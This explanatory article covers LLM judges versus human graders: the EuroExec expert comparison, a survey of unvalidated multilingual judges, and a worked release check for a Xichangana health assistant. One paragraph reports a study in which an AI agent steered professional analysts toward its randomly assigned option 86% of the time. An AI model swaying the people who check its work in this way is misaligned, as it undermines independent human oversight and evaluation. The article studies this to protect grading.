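The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. Human evaluators compare every piece of the agents' work with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

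### Experts and a judge on the same business questions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) directly compared expert graders with a judge. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on business cases they had worked on in Europe, and six models answered them. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They marked it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, checked it against the question author's list of requirements, and ranked it against the other five answers. Each expert needed about five hours per question, so the grading took more than 4,000 hours in total.

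DeepSeek V4 Pro then did the same job. Its rankings of the six answers agreed with an individual expert's more closely (a Kendall's tau of 0.47) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34). Its average scores also put the models in the same order as the experts' did:

| Model | Experts' mark (1 to 5) | Judge's mark (1 to 5) | Requirements met, experts | Requirements met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
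| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 62% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 52% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 48% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 38% | 27% |

A company that only wanted to know which model was best could have used the judge and saved the 4,000 hours. The judge would have been much less useful for deciding whether a model was good enough. If the company required an average mark of at least 4.0, only Fable 5 would qualify on the experts' scores, but GPT-5.5 would also qualify on the judge's. If models instead had to meet at least 55% of the requirements, both would qualify on the experts' scores, but only Fable 5 would on the judge's.

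Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge overrates the best models and underrates the worst. This is true of the marks, but on the list of requirements the judge was stricter with every model. They also attribute the judge's high correlation with the experts to its exaggerated scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation (tau) depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scale doesn't change. The judge may simply have put the stronger models first on most questions, an order that would agree fairly well with almost any expert's. They also tested only this one judge.

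The automated grader in OpenAI's GDPval also agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But this agreement rate doesn't show how far the grader's average scores were from the experts', and a release threshold depends on those averages.

The EuroExec experts' average marks for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29, so a decision shouldn't rest on one expert's opinion of a few answers. Averages over many questions were much more consistent. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient experts ranked the models in nearly the same order, and a random sample of 100 questions was typically enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% significance level. At ten expert hours per question, that sample would have taken about 1,000 hours.

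The study's main comparison with people is less convincing. Experts wrote answers to 33 questions, and the graders passed 92% of these, compared with 57% of Fable 5's answers to the full set. But these experts had also written the lists of requirements, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also revised each question or its list until a smaller model missed at least 40% of the requirements, which made the test harder for models in particular.

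Arnal and colleagues admit that their evaluation is hard to repeat. New experts would produce different numbers, and the original experts become harder to rehire over time, so adding new models eventually means running the whole study again. Newer versions have already followed Fable 5. A developer who expects to repeat an evaluation can keep some of the old answers and mix them with the new ones. If a new panel marks the old answers more strictly, the developer will know that stricter marking explains part of a drop in the product's score.

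### Languages in which nobody has checked the judge

In many languages, nobody has compared an LLM judge with people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found 650 papers about LLM judging up to November 2025. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual work or languages with few digital resources, and in 33 of these a model graded the output of a system or a person.

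Twenty-three of the 33 papers compared the judge with human grades or known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where existing ratings made this easy. Eight papers reported no check of any kind. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of text in Nepali, and another used three models to score answers in Yoruba.

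The researchers describe this as a tendency to overtrust judges. They infer it from the missing checks and didn't measure trust directly, and their keyword search will have missed some relevant papers. But the studies they cite give good reasons to check. In one, the consistency of judges' verdicts across 25 languages was low, with a kappa of about 0.3, and it was especially poor in low-resource languages. In another, GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human opinions differed, especially in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

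The survey offers a checklist for researchers and reviewers, along with four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language in which it will be used.
- Have people grade at least a small part of the material, and report their command of the language and knowledge of the subject.
- Use an ordinary metric where it works as well or better. One that counts the character sequences an answer shares with a reference, for example, can reveal that a system replied in the wrong variety of a language.
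- Treat linguistic ability and cultural knowledge as separate, and consider whether the judge knows the subject, such as medicine or law.

A developer can apply the same advice to a product.

### A health assistant in Xichangana

Suppose a company wants to release a health assistant in Xichangana, a language of southern Mozambique with few digital texts. None of the 33 papers covers it. When Ochieng and colleagues had judges score health stories for a Xichangana community, the scores were far too high, even though the stories weren't written in Xichangana. The company has 2,000 test questions from local clinics. It might plan its release check as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

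| Quality | Who grades | Reference | Sample | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | An ordinary program | Written rules, such as a length limit and the emergency number | All 2,000 answers | An urgent case without the emergency number, or more than 1% of answers breaking other rules |
| Fluency | Two native speakers | Their own command of the language | 200 random answers | More than 5% are hard to understand |
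| Medical fact | Two clinicians who speak Xichangana | Current national treatment guidelines | 300 random answers | A single dangerous error |
| Cultural fit | Three members of the community | Their own reactions | 100 random answers | At least two of the three object to more than 10% |

The company shouldn't average the four results, because good formatting doesn't make up for a wrong dose. Each quality has to pass separately.

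An LLM judge can still score fluency while the company is developing the assistant, if it agrees with the native speakers on answers they have graded. The judges of Bashkir text would have failed this test.

The clinicians' sample is larger because dangerous errors may be rare. If 1% of the assistant's answers were dangerous, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%. With only 50 answers, the chance would be about 60%, so finding none would be very weak evidence. The rule allows no dangerous errors, so even an assistant that averages one per 500 answers would fail about 45% of the time. A company that can't accept this needs a larger sample and a rule that allows a few errors.

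The community members have no guideline to follow, but they may notice things that a judge or a clinician from elsewhere would miss, such as a patient disrespectfully wearing a hat to an appointment.

If a clinician or community member needs five minutes per answer and a native speaker grading fluency needs two, the whole check takes about 90 hours. That is a lot of time for every prompt change, but not for a release that thousands of patients may rely on. Between releases, the company can use language-model judges and the kind of regression tests Anthropic's guide describes.

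### Using judges' disagreements to find errors

Clinicians who speak Xichangana may be scarce, and judges can help the company use their time well. Suppose two judges from different companies grade all 2,000 answers with the treatment guidelines in front of them. An early version of the assistant has made 100 dangerous errors, distributed like this:

| Judges' verdicts | Answers | Dangerous errors |
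|---|---|---|
| One passes and one fails | 200 | 40 |
| Both fail | 50 | 25 |
| Both pass | 1,750 | 35 |

If the clinicians read the 250 answers that at least one judge failed, they will find 65 dangerous errors, about five times as many as the 12 or 13 they would find on average in 250 random answers. Some disagreements will also reveal questions on which the clinicians disagree among themselves, as happened with the riddles that Nguyen and colleagues studied. The company can ask for a ruling on those questions.

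But suppose the company corrects the 65 errors and has the judges grade the answers again. Both judges accept the remaining 35 errors, so the new grades will show no dangerous errors. Adding more judges may not help much, since Kohli found that even models from different companies share many of their errors.

A random sample can reveal these shared errors because it doesn't depend on the judges' verdicts. After the corrections, 300 random answers would contain about five of the remaining errors on average, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. The release check should therefore use a random sample, ideally of answers to new questions, while the flagged answers are most useful for finding problems to fix. The company shouldn't report the error rate among flagged answers as the assistant's error rate, because it is 26%, while the true rate before any corrections was 5%.

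The clinicians should grade the answers before they see the judges' verdicts. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The analysts were working with the agent rather than grading answers, so the effect on clinicians may be smaller. Still, if clinicians merely follow the judges, their grades will add little information. Mixing flagged answers with random ones also keeps clinicians from guessing the verdicts.

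A person should also check every grade the company uses to test its judges. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* recommends this because grades written by a model may contain the mistakes the test is supposed to detect.

### When no qualified grader is available

If a company can't find two clinicians who speak Xichangana, a judge's score may be little better than no score, because nobody knows the judge's error rates without human grades. Suppose the judge passes 90% of all the answers and 95% of the good ones. Under the correction formula, the true score is 94% if the judge also fails 95% of the bad answers, but 67% if it fails only 20% of them, and the company can't tell from the judge's output which is right.

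The company hasn't measured medical accuracy in Xichangana. The release report should say so and not substitute the judge's 90% or a score for the Portuguese version. If the report mentions the judge's score, it should say that nobody has validated it.

The company may be able to measure part of what it wants to know by having a translator put the answers into Portuguese for clinicians who don't speak Xichangana. The clinicians would catch many wrong facts, but the translator might unconsciously correct an ambiguous instruction about a dose or introduce a new mistake. The result would describe the accuracy of the translations, and native speakers would still have to check whether patients understand the originals. People who can judge cultural fit should be much easier to find, because they are the intended users. If the company can't find three of them to read 100 answers, it will probably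 also struggle to notice when the assistant is failing its users.

Withholding the health assistant could also harm patients. Some may have no doctor nearby, and others may already use a general chatbot that nobody has tested in their language either. So the company can sometimes release the assistant before measuring every quality, but someone has to take responsibility for the risk. The company could begin by limiting the assistant to opening hours, appointment reminders and a fixed set of answers that clinicians have approved and translators have checked. It could also run a small trial in clinics where bilingual nurses read every reply before the patient sees it. The nurses' corrections would protect patients and give the company some of the human grades it lacked.
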